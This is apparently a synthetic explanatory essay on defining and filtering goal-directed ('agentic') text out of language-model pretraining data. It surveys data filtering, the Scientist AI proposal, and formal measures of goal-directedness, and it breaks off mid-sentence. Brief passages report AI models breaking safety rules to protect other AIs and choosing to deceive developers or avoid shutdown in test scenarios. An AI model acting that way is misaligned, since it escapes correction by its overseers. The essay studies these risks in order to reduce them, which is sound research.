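# Defining and detecting agentic content in language model pretraining data

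## What is an agentic-content filter, and why would anyone want one?

An agentic-content filter is a program that removes text showing goal-directed behaviour from a language model's training data. Such text is called "agentic content", and what qualifies depends on the definition used. A software agent's log of booking a flight would qualify under almost any definition, while a novel might qualify under some and not others. The idea comes from AI safety research, where some people hope to build systems that understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Nobody appears to have published such a filter for pretraining data, so most of what anyone can say about one comes from existing filters for other kinds of text.

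### Pretraining and its filters

A large language model starts as a neural network with random settings. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the settings to give the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Formally, the model is a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each token given all those before it. The model learns something about facts, reasoning and people because this helps it predict text, even though the training procedure doesn't explicitly target them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has some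 grasp of multiplication. Later phases, together called post-training, turn the predictor into an assistant.

Pretraining text comes largely from crawls of the public web, and developers discard much of it before training. They drop duplicates, spam and pages in languages they do not want, then score each remaining document (a whole item, such as a web page) for quality. In one common method, which *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes, a large model rates some documents and a small model learns to predict the ratings. Most leading developers also do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists personal data and "not safe for work" material among the things its developers filtered out.

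A few teams have filtered for narrower targets. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) targeted knowledge related to biological threats. It used a list of words such as "pathogen" to flag documents, which a small classifier then judged. The filtering took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training. Anthropic removed potentially harmful information from the data and trained new models from scratch. The models' scores on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams but kept their performance in biology and other subjects.

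An agentic-content filter would sit at the same point in the pipeline, but the task would be harder because people pursue goals in text about every topic, whereas medicine is a topic with its own vocabulary.

### The safety argument

The case for such a filter starts from the fact that people write with goals, such as persuading someone, selling something or getting help with a tax form, and the people they write about usually have goals too. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that a predictor trained on raw human text therefore learns not only facts but also how agents use language to get what they want. Marks and colleagues show a short story that a pretrained Claude model completed, in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. Completing that story requires some model of what each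 of them believes and wants.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the mechanism on a toy dataset. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten propositions, from three types of author. Some believed a set of propositions A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The articles weren't labeled by author type. Andreas trained a small network to predict them, and a linear readout of its internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time. These simulated authors have beliefs but no goals, so the experiment shows only that prediction can lead a model to represent what type of author is writing and to generate text to match.

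Acting on goals is a further step. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompt leads a model to imitate some type of person, who may have goals nobody put in the prompt, and that the model then writes the words that carry out those goals. If the model has tools, those words become actions. They worry most about goals that serve almost any other goal, such as self-preservation and power. *AI Safety* (2026) offers imitation of human drives as a possible explanation for some current misbehaviour, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AIs, though this is still a conjecture.

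If models learn goal-directedness from demonstrations in their pretraining data (text that records someone's choices in pursuit of a goal), removing those demonstrations should leave less of it to learn. This argument often conflates an ability with a tendency. A model might lose the ability to carry out a twelve-step plan and still favour self-preserving answers, or the reverse. Anyone who proposes a filter has to say which of the two it should reduce, because they need different tests.

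A filter's usefulness also depends on how much of a model's agency comes from pretraining. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. To the extent that it does, filtering the pretraining data would not prevent those goals.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that is capable but has no goals, the Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero is now developing. They divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which range from none for a person with locked-in syndrome to a great many for a model with internet access. Goal-directedness means that, other things equal, the system favours one outcome in its environment over another, as a chess program favours winning. Intelligence is the ability to acquire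 knowledge and reason with it. In their view, a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control.

The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, do away with goal-directedness and cut affordances down to reporting probabilities. One component, the world model, proposes causal theories T that might explain the data D, and weights each by its Bayesian posterior. A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses it by being long: every extra bit in its description halves its prior probability. The other component, the inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

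P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

The data and the prior determine this number, so the system cannot choose a reply for its effects. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, and the system keeps no memory between questions. A real neural network would only approximate the formula, and handling the error is a large part of the research plan.

The proposal deals with imitation by relabelling text rather than removing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training data that marks claims as claims, though it gives requirements for this step and not a finished algorithm. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the relabelling stops the predictor from copying the scheming and self-preservation in ordinary writing. Removing such text might even do harm, because one job of the Scientist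 AI is to vet the plans of other AI systems, and to do that it must predict how agents behave, including deceitful ones. The filter would make more sense for someone who agrees that imitation is a problem but is training an ordinary next-token predictor.

The 2025 paper classes a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text as not goal-directed, since it prefers no outcome to any other. Yet the paper also warns that the same model imitates agents with goals. The two statements are consistent if the goals belong to the character in the text. If someone puts a goal in the prompt and carries out whatever the model writes, the result is roughly what a person with that goal would have done. On this reading, a filter could only make the imitations rarer or less competent, because the predictor itself was never goal-directed.

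### Developers who want the opposite

Much of the industry is trying to make models better agents, so it adds the material that this filter would remove. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes pretraining objectives that encourage models to produce well-formed calls to software tools, and later tuning on trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions directed at a task. The Hephaestus project gathered agent data for continued pretraining. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project to predict how computer environments respond to an agent's actions, uses trajectories as its training data. It also filters that data, but it removes empty turns and screens on which nothing changed, so that better examples of action remain.

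This practice lends some support to the filter's premise, because if agent data improves a model's agentic skills, a model trained without it should be less capable. But concentrated tool-use logs may teach a skill that the scattered demonstrations in ordinary web pages barely affect, in which case removing those pages would achieve little.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can go wrong by removing text it should keep or by keeping text it should remove. The table below uses invented numbers for a corpus of a million documents.

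| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 90,000 (true positives) | 10,000 (false negatives) | 100,000 |
| Not agentic | 30,000 (false positives) | 870,000 (true negatives) | 900,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 880,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the corpus that belongs to the category, here 10%. Precision is the share of the removed text that belongs to the category, here 90,000 out of 120,000 documents, or 75%. Recall is the share of the category that the filter removes, here 90%. The residual is the agentic text that the filter misses, here 10,000 documents, or about 1.1% of what the model will train on. At the same rates, a corpus of a billion documents would have a residual of ten million. Plain accuracy is 96% in this example, but it is not very informative, since a filter that removed nothing would score 90%.

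Most classifiers give each text a score, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. By default, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In one experiment, they varied the threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They also found that a poor classifier could still work well at a lower threshold, given enough pretraining compute. That result is for medical text, a category whose boundary is easier to draw than that of agentic content.

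These figures can't be interpreted without a fixed definition of agentic content. For example, a forum thread might describe a person trying three ways to revive a dead router until one works. A filter should remove the thread if the definition covers any record of someone choosing steps toward a goal, but keep it if the definition covers only the logs of software agents, even though the classifier gives the thread the same score in both cases.

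The definition also determines what the model loses. Nearly every human text has an author with a purpose, so a broad enough definition would cover nearly everything, and a filter with perfect recall would then leave almost nothing to train on. A narrower definition can lower precision. If only 1% of the million documents qualify and the classifier errs at the same rates as in the table, it removes 9,000 agentic documents along with 33,000 others, and precision drops from 75% to 21%.

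### Has anyone built one?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built an agentic-content filter. The nearest proposal is from Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, who suggested having a language model score all pretraining text for deception, power-seeking or any other trait a developer names, then discarding the worst text and rewriting the middling text. Clarke estimated that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3, but did not train any models to test the idea. The suggested targets are harmful kinds of goal pursuit, so the filter would leave text about harmless goals, such as planning a garden, unchanged.

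The most similar filter that researchers have tested by training models removes text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, catching general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. They then gave their models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. A model with 6.9 billion parameters chose the misaligned action 45% of the time after ordinary pretraining and 31% after pretraining on the filtered text. So removing text can shift a tendency, at least as written multiple-choice questions measure it. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered corpus, at about 1% of the tokens, had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 9%. Neither result shows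 what would happen if someone removed people's plans and decisions, which the blocklist mostly leaves alone.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), an experiment on how a model's conception of itself affects its behaviour, uses the criterion closest to an agentic one. The experiment excluded any stated or implied preference, desire, intention or action from its 6,000 short training dialogues, so that the model's later behaviour could not have come directly from the data. A separate model could check every dialogue because this was fine-tuning, a much smaller round of training after pretraining. Pretraining corpora, by contrast, contain at least hundreds of millions of documents.

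## What makes a text a demonstration of goal-directed behaviour?

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several definitions of goal-directed behaviour, but they meant them for things that act, such as mice, thermostats and game-playing programs. A text does not act, though it may describe someone who does, as the thread about the dead router describes the router's owner, and somebody usually wrote it for a reason. Anyone applying these definitions to a training corpus therefore has to choose whose behaviour to test, and has only the text as evidence.

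Attributing goals is difficult even when researchers can watch the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method does it reliably. They had a language model move through small mazes to a goal square, and in some mazes they left a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its route alone doesn't show whether getting the key was a goal or a mistake about how to reach the exit. Partly because behaviour can mislead in this way, the researchers also examined the model's internal state, which nobody can do with a web page's author.

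### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the most influential definition, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971). Taking the intentional stance towards a thing means treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts well really has beliefs and desires.

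Taken alone, the test is too permissive, since one can predict that a dropped stone will fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes a comparative version, under which the intentional stance must predict the behaviour more efficiently than the alternatives do. The stone fails this version because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

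The router thread passes. A reader who assumes the owner wants to get back online can predict that each new attempt will be another plausible fix and that the attempts will stop once one works. But a technician who knows the manufacturer's troubleshooting checklist could predict the same steps from it, without considering what the owner wants. Dennett accepted that whether a thing is an intentional system depends on the strategy someone uses to predict it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system. This is a less serious problem for a filter than it sounds, because a developer can use the same predictor for the whole corpus, which at least makes the labels repeatable.

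### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a probability. An observer sees a system receive inputs x and produce outputs y. A device hypothesis d maps what has happened so far directly to the next output. An agent hypothesis names a goal u and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for that goal, with some rate of error. The observer averages over the hypotheses of each type, giving each a weight w:

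M_device(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u would produce those outputs. If p is the prior probability that the system is an agent, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = p · M_agent / (p · M_agent + (1 − p) · M_device)

Orseau and colleagues set p to one half. The weights can favour hypotheses with short descriptions. AlphaGo's network then looks like an agent, even though it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

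Suppose that someone takes six steps in a corridor, all towards the east end. A device steps either way with probability 0.5, so it produces this walk with probability 0.5⁶, or 0.0156. An agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.9, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end, so the probability is ½ · 0.9⁶ + ½ · 0.1⁶, or 0.2657. That makes the walk about 17 times as likely to come from an agent. With a prior of 0.1 for an agent,

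P(agent | walk) = 0.1 · 0.2657 / (0.1 · 0.2657 + 0.9 · 0.0156) ≈ 0.65

The answer would be 0.24 after three steps and 0.95 after ten. Short passages therefore give weak evidence, even when everything in them supports the same conclusion.

The answer also depends on which devices the observer considers. A device that picks a direction at random and then keeps to it with probability 0.9 at each step produces the walk with probability 0.5 · 0.9⁵, or 0.295. If the observer considers this device instead of the coin-flipping one, the probability of an agent drops to 0.09. In a bare corridor, moving towards a goal looks the same as simply continuing in one direction.

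Obstacles help to distinguish agents from devices. Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went directly to a balloon along a path with corners, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the evidence favoured a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, so behaviour doesn't have to be competent to count as goal-directed under this method. Samengo (2017) also stresses obstacles in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describing goal-directed agents as reaching the same end from many starting points and typically getting round what is in their way. A text normally records one attempt from one starting point, so a blocked path and a change of plan may be the best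 evidence of goal-directed behaviour it contains.

### Causal and entropy-based measures

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to plug a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse on ice between two squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly in the left-hand square and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose, it sets off away from the cheese.

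Formally, write D̃ for the mouse's decision rule and W̃ for the rule by which the world produces some later outcome W, such as getting the cheese. The decision rule responds to W̃ if, with the other rules held fixed, there are two settings w and w′ for which

P(D̃ | do(W̃ = w)) ≠ P(D̃ | do(W̃ = w′))

where "do" means that an experimenter imposes the setting. To count W as something the mouse values for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues require the response to persist when W has no further effects. They also require it to vanish when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything.

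A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do meet the definition. Similarly, a recipe doesn't change when a reader's oven runs hot, but its author would have written different instructions for a different oven. The definition therefore excludes texts on their own, but includes nearly all texts when considered together with their authors.

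*Discovering Agents* also relies on experiments, which cannot be run on a corpus. The closest substitute is a passage in which circumstances change and someone responds, such as by looking for a key when a door is locked. This is a weak substitute because a novelist can invent both the change and the response.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Starting from a possible goal, expressed as a utility function U, they find the most random policy that achieves each attainable level of success. They then measure how much better the best of these policies predicts the actual behaviour π than uniform guessing does:

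MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

The policies π′ are the maximally random ones just described, D runs over the decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an expected log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing between two directions, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score the maximum, 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. In text, a saboteur would therefore score the same as a loyal employee.

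The score has two limits when applied to text. First, computing it requires running other policies in the same environment. A developer might manage that for a shell log, by re-creating the machine and trying other commands, but not for a memoir. Second, the score is uninformative for some goals. Any fixed pattern of behaviour is perfectly directed at producing exactly that behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against its own text output would reveal little. Likewise, every document perfectly achieves the goal of containing the words it contains, so a definition has to require goals about something other than the text itself.

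Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They acknowledge that MEG gives every policy in that maze a score of zero, which is the right result for a filter. Their stronger point is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse's behaviour may fit three goals at once: getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese and relieving hunger. The difference doesn't matter for a filter that only detects whether somebody is pursuing a goal, but it does for one that targets a particular goal, such as gaining power.

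Success is a poor guide as well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the abilities it has:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. It tested language models on building towers from blocks, and most did worse than their separately measured abilities allowed, often because they measured the blocks too few times before building. By this definition, a novice who tries everything they know and never fixes a router can be as goal-directed as an expert who fixes it at once. The measure is hard to apply to a text, since a forum thread rarely shows what its author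 could have done.

### Clues in the grammar

In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed that a participant in a sentence is more agent-like the more "proto-agent" properties the verb implies it has. He listed four: acting voluntarily, being sentient, causing an event or a change in something else, and moving relative to something else. He tentatively added a fifth, existing independently of the event. "Maria opened the valve to drain the tank" implies most of these. In "The storm flooded the cellar", the storm causes a change but has no will or senses. In "Maria waited for the bus", Maria acts voluntarily but doesn't change anything.

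The useful properties for a filter are volition and instigation (causing the event). Requiring both would exclude Maria at the bus stop, while accepting either would include the storm. One rough check is whether the clause can take "deliberately" or "in order to". Software could look for these clues sentence by sentence in billions of documents, but it couldn't apply an experiment designed for a mouse that way.

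Criteria based on verbs and volitional subjects miss some of the clearest cases. A list of chess moves records a series of deliberate choices but contains no verbs, and a shell log contains few. Company histories are full of volitional subjects, but a sentence such as "The board resolved to enter the Asian market" gives a deliberate actor and a goal with almost no information about how anyone pursued it.

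### Demonstration and depiction

The company history is a depiction because it attributes a goal to the board without recording the choices that followed. A demonstration records those choices, so a model that predicts the text has to predict them too. For example, "Amira wanted the council seat, and after a hard campaign she won it" is a depiction. It would become a demonstration if it described how she gave up on leaflets after nobody read them, began calling on people at home, and spent the final week in the two streets that were still undecided.

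Andreas describes an experiment that shows what predicting the second kind of text can require of a model. The texts were adventure games and simple laboratory protocols, in which observations alternate with actions. To predict them well, the models had to track the state of each object, and a linear readout of their internal representations recovered those states with up to 97% accuracy. When the researchers edited the representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one, the models never produced an instruction to pour it out. This is evidence about beliefs that guide action, but it doesn't show that the models represented the experimenter's goal.

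The agent-and-device comparison suggests a way to score demonstrations. A developer could take the choices that a passage records and ask how much easier they are to predict for someone who knows the goal:

score = log p(choices | situation, goal) − log p(choices | situation)

A depiction would score low because it contains few choices to predict. But the score is flawed because a capable model may infer the goal from the opening lines, and then telling it the goal doesn't improve its predictions. The comparison would work better with a predictor that can't infer goals, such as the simple devices in the corridor.

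Removing demonstrations but keeping depictions makes more sense for removing a skill than for reducing a tendency. People may learn skills mainly from examples, but a tendency could spread through description alone. Much of the text about AI that Tice and colleagues removed was presumably depiction, yet removing it made their model less likely to choose misaligned actions.

### Whose goal?

Annotators who agree on all of this could still label the same page differently, because "goal-directed text" can refer to any of three goals. The first is a goal that someone pursues in the text, such as Amira's council seat. The second is the reader's goal, as when a guide to running for office helps the reader win a seat, even if it describes no campaign. The third is the writer's goal, which for the guide might be to sell copies.

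The author's goal is nearly always there. Andreas models the production of text as a chain. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U. A corpus shows only the utterances, whose distribution is

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D)

summed over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that writers might have. Web text comes mostly from people who, at the time of writing, were trying to achieve something by it. Andreas notes some exceptions, namely text produced by automated processes and text written with no particular intention to communicate.

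Models learn to represent authors' goals. In one experiment that Andreas reviews, researchers trained a small network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was praising or criticising the product, and it predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Another group asked a language model questions that people often get wrong. It answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58% after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

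Ignoring the author's goal keeps the amount of flagged text manageable, but lets through some of the text that safety researchers worry about most. A phishing email may mention no goal and describe no action. Its author pursues the goal entirely through the choice of words, so a model learns the technique by predicting those words. A developer could make an exception for manipulative writing, but would then have to judge the author's motive, which is much harder to identify from the text than a described obstacle such as a locked gate.

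### Eight passages

The table below sorts out the three goals in eight invented passages.

| Text | Passage | Goal pursued in it | Goal it helps a reader pursue | Author's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | "Ines found the back gate chained, so she went round by the river, where the guard would not see her lamp." | Get in unseen | None | Entertain |
| Recipe | "Whisk the eggs and sugar until pale, then fold in the flour. If the batter is stiff, add milk." | None | Bake a cake | Teach, or attract visitors |
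| Chess strategy note | "With king and rook against king, confine the enemy king before you start giving check." | None | Win the endgame | Teach |
| Shell log | "make: ssl.h not found / apt install libssl-dev: done / make: build complete" | Build a program | Fix the same error | None for the machine's lines |
| Commit message | "Retry failed uploads, because users on trains were losing photos." | Stop losing photos | Understand the code | Explain a change |
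| Support chat | "I restarted it twice and the light is still red, so I've swapped the cable." | Repair a router | Repair a similar fault | Get help |
| Weather report | "A cold front will cross the region overnight and bring rain by dawn." | None | Plan the day | Inform |
| Obituary | "Determined to be a doctor, she worked nights for six years and opened the valley's first clinic." | Become a doctor | None | Honour her |

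The next table applies the definitions to the people and things described in the passages, not to the writers. The second column combines the intentional stance with the agent-and-device comparison. The third records any sign of the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require, although a passage can only suggest it. MEG has no column because none of the passages contains enough information to compute it.

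| Text | Does a goal predict the actions better than a mechanism? | Does anyone adapt? | Volitional subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Yes | Yes, to the chained gate | Ines | Demonstration |
| Recipe | No actions recorded | Only in an instruction | Implied "you" | Neither (procedural text) |
| Chess strategy note | No actions recorded | No | "You" | Neither (procedural text) |
| Shell log | Yes | Yes, to the missing file | None stated | Demonstration |
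| Commit message | Weakly, from one choice | Yes, to the lost photos | None stated | Depiction |
| Support chat | Yes | Yes, to the red light | "I" | Demonstration |
| Weather report | No | No | None | Neither |
| Obituary | Yes, loosely | No | "She" | Depiction |

A filter for authors' goals would remove all eight texts, if the person typing the commands counts as the author of the log. A filter for goals pursued in the text would remove five, and restricting it to demonstrations would reduce that to three. A filter that relied on explicitly volitional subjects would miss one of those three, the shell log, and wrongly remove the obituary. The recipe and the chess note most clearly serve a reader's goal, but neither shows anyone pursuing one.

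A usable definition could combine the parts that pass these tests. A passage would count as a demonstration if it records at least two choices by some actor, other than choices of wording, and if knowing the actor's goal makes those choices much easier to predict. A person could apply this definition without mathematics, and so could a language model given it as an instruction, much as the Hephaestus project put its own definition into a labelling prompt. The minimum of two is arbitrary, but some minimum is necessary because a single step, as in the corridor example, is very weak evidence of a goal.

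A small addition can turn a passage into a demonstration. The obituary would become one if it added that the council refused her a building, so she treated patients in a barn until the newspapers noticed and the council gave in. Many real obituaries contain a sentence or two like that.

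## Do stories, conversations and logs count?

Stories, conversations and logs are hard to classify under a definition like this one because they can all record people pursuing goals, but often incompletely. Stories tend to skip steps, conversations often end before anyone knows the result, and logs rarely include the goal.

The answer also depends on how strict the definition is. The narrow definition is the one just given for demonstrations, which requires at least two choices. The broad definition covers any text in which somebody acts to achieve a goal, even if the text only summarises what they did.

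Psychologists who study how children understand stories use a similar test. Burris and Brown (2014), in *When all children comprehend*, list goals, attempts and outcomes as the basic elements of a story's goal structure. For example, a boy wants to eat, so he makes a sandwich, and the attempt succeeds or fails. A main goal can also produce smaller ones. In the picture book *Frog, Where Are You?*, a boy who wants to find his frog has to look in his boot, then outside, then in the woods.

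*Shared and divergent patterns in narrative skills*, a comparison of monolingual and bilingual children, scores these elements. A complete sequence earns three points, an incomplete one that includes a goal earns two, and an attempt with an outcome but no goal earns one. A filter for demonstrations would need a different ranking, because the attempts contain the choices. The doctor's obituary would earn two points for its goal and outcome, while a list of chess moves with the final result would earn only one, even though it records dozens of choices.

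### Stories

The main reason to include stories is that continuing one often depends on what the characters want, as with Linda and David. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, a small language model that fills in hidden words, on two billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, while a quarter of the other's training text came from novels. On novels outside both training sets, the version trained partly on fiction correctly predicted 66% of the hidden words, compared with 54% for the other. On Wikipedia articles, it was better at predicting about two dozen words, including "want", "know" and "she", but slightly worse overall.

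Roland and So then looked for the passages that training on fiction had made easiest to predict. All fifty passages they sampled had several characters. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. This suggests fiction teaches a model something about intentions, but a character can want to argue without planning anything.

Real stories often include both a goal and its outcome. Rahimtoroghi, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling Protagonist Goals and Desires in First-Person Narrative*, collected 3,680 statements from personal blogs in which the writer had wanted, hoped or arranged to do something, with five sentences of context on either side. Readers judged that 53% of these desires came true and 31% did not, and couldn't tell for another 14%. The share with a known outcome is probably lower in blogs generally, because the researchers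 chose verbs that reliably introduce a goal that the surrounding text also discusses. The labels also don't show how many choices came between the desire and the outcome. One blogger, tired of paperwork, considers a magazine or a television show, realises that a run would be better, and goes for one. That story has a goal, an attempt and an outcome, but arguably only one choice, so it would meet the broad definition but not the narrow one.

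Fiction is also an unreliable record of what works, since Ines's plan may succeed only because the novelist needs it to. Memoirs are better evidence because their writers faced real obstacles. A model could still learn from novels how characters in danger tend to act. Removing fiction therefore makes more sense for someone worried about a tendency, such as self-preservation, than for someone worried about a practical skill.

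Removing all stories could also damage abilities that the developer wants to keep. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) identified 1,211 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that were more active on story-like text. The more story-like a text was, the more disabling these features worsened the model's predictions (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.04 for randomly chosen features). In the larger models they tested, disabling such features also impaired story completion and answers to questions about narratives, without comparable harm on a science test. However, disabling parts of a trained model is different from never training it on stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) found little research on how the amount and type of narrative in pretraining data affects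 models, even for narrative tasks.

### Measuring stories in a pretraining corpus

The most detailed measurement of stories in pretraining data comes from Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They rated short passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, on eleven dimensions instead of sorting them into stories and non-stories.

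| Element | Dimensions | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Focalization (how far a character's perspective shapes the passage), emotion, cognition, change of state, conflict | 1 to 5 |
| Setting | Concreteness, grounding in time, grounding in place, sensory detail | 1 to 5 |
| Events | Order in time, causal links | Share of neighbouring event pairs |

The researchers drew about 51 million three-sentence passages from 15 million documents and used an existing classifier to score how likely each was to be narrative. They labelled 400 passages by hand and used them to check three large language models. They chose one, Gemma 4, to label 25,000 passages for agency and setting, and a separate 25,000 for relations between events. They then trained NarraBERT, a pair of small distilled classifiers, on those labels. NarraBERT matched the human labels about as well as the large models did. The researchers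 used it to score about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents, and called the resulting dataset NarraDolma.

The agency scores cluster near 1, the bottom of the scale, while the setting scores are more spread out. Web text often includes dates and place names but rarely shows what someone thinks or feels. The researchers drew three quarters of the sample from passages that the first classifier rated as probably narrative, so agency scores would presumably be even lower in a random sample of Dolma.

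Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, score high on focalization and conflict, and Wikipedia scores low on both. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections also score high on focalization. But documents within these categories vary too much for a developer to remove agentic stories by dropping a few sources or formats. The average spread of scores within a source is 96% of the spread across the whole sample, compared with 92% within a topic and 89% within a format. Reddit's is 109%, so two random Reddit threads typically differ at least as much as two random documents from the whole sample. Dropping Reddit would discard many threads with little narrative and leave similar stories in other sources.

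A text can score high on agency without anyone in it pursuing a goal. The five dimensions measure perspective, emotion, thought, change and conflict, and a frightened earthquake survivor who is only waiting for rescue could score high on all of them. Only the cognition scale explicitly mentions goals, and it combines them with beliefs and reasoning. The labelling prompt's example of a top cognition score is a woman who keeps wondering why people were quiet in a meeting. Conversely, "He tried the door, then the window, then broke the glass" would probably score low on perspective and emotion, although it describes three attempts to get in.

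Psychologists also use "agency" in a sense closer to the filter's. *BERTAgent* presents a classifier for agency understood as goal-orientation and achievement. In its documentation, "striving to achieve my goals" scores 0.73 and "struggling to achieve my goals" scores −0.67, though both describe someone pursuing a goal. Treating strongly negative scores as agentic too wouldn't solve the problem, because "unable to survive" scores −0.57 and doesn't describe anyone pursuing a goal.

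A story detector based on NarraDolma's scores would also miss most tutorials. They score high on concreteness but low on most other dimensions, and the labelling instructions call for low focalization scores for the "you" of instructional text. Johnson and colleagues also excluded source code, scientific papers and a collection of questions and answers, so their results provide little evidence about technical troubleshooting or logs. Their three-sentence passages are too short to link a goal that a character states in one chapter to an action in the next.

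### Conversations

In a conversation, the people writing are also the people acting. Marks and colleagues argue that a model has to simulate the participants in a forum discussion, including their goals, to predict how it continues. This supports counting conversations, but the narrow definition excludes choices of wording, and a conversation can seem to consist only of those. The exclusion prevents a text from counting just because its author had a purpose. It makes less sense for an offer, a request for information or a suggested repair, because each changes what the other person can do next. A conversation should count when one person makes at least two such moves towards the same goal.

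Negotiations usually meet this standard. Suppose that someone selling a bicycle asks for £200, rejects £150, and then offers £180 with a lock included. A model can predict the next offer more accurately if it has worked out that the seller needs at least £170. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) built this idea into a negotiating model by giving it its goals g along with the conversation so far, so that it generated each word x_t from

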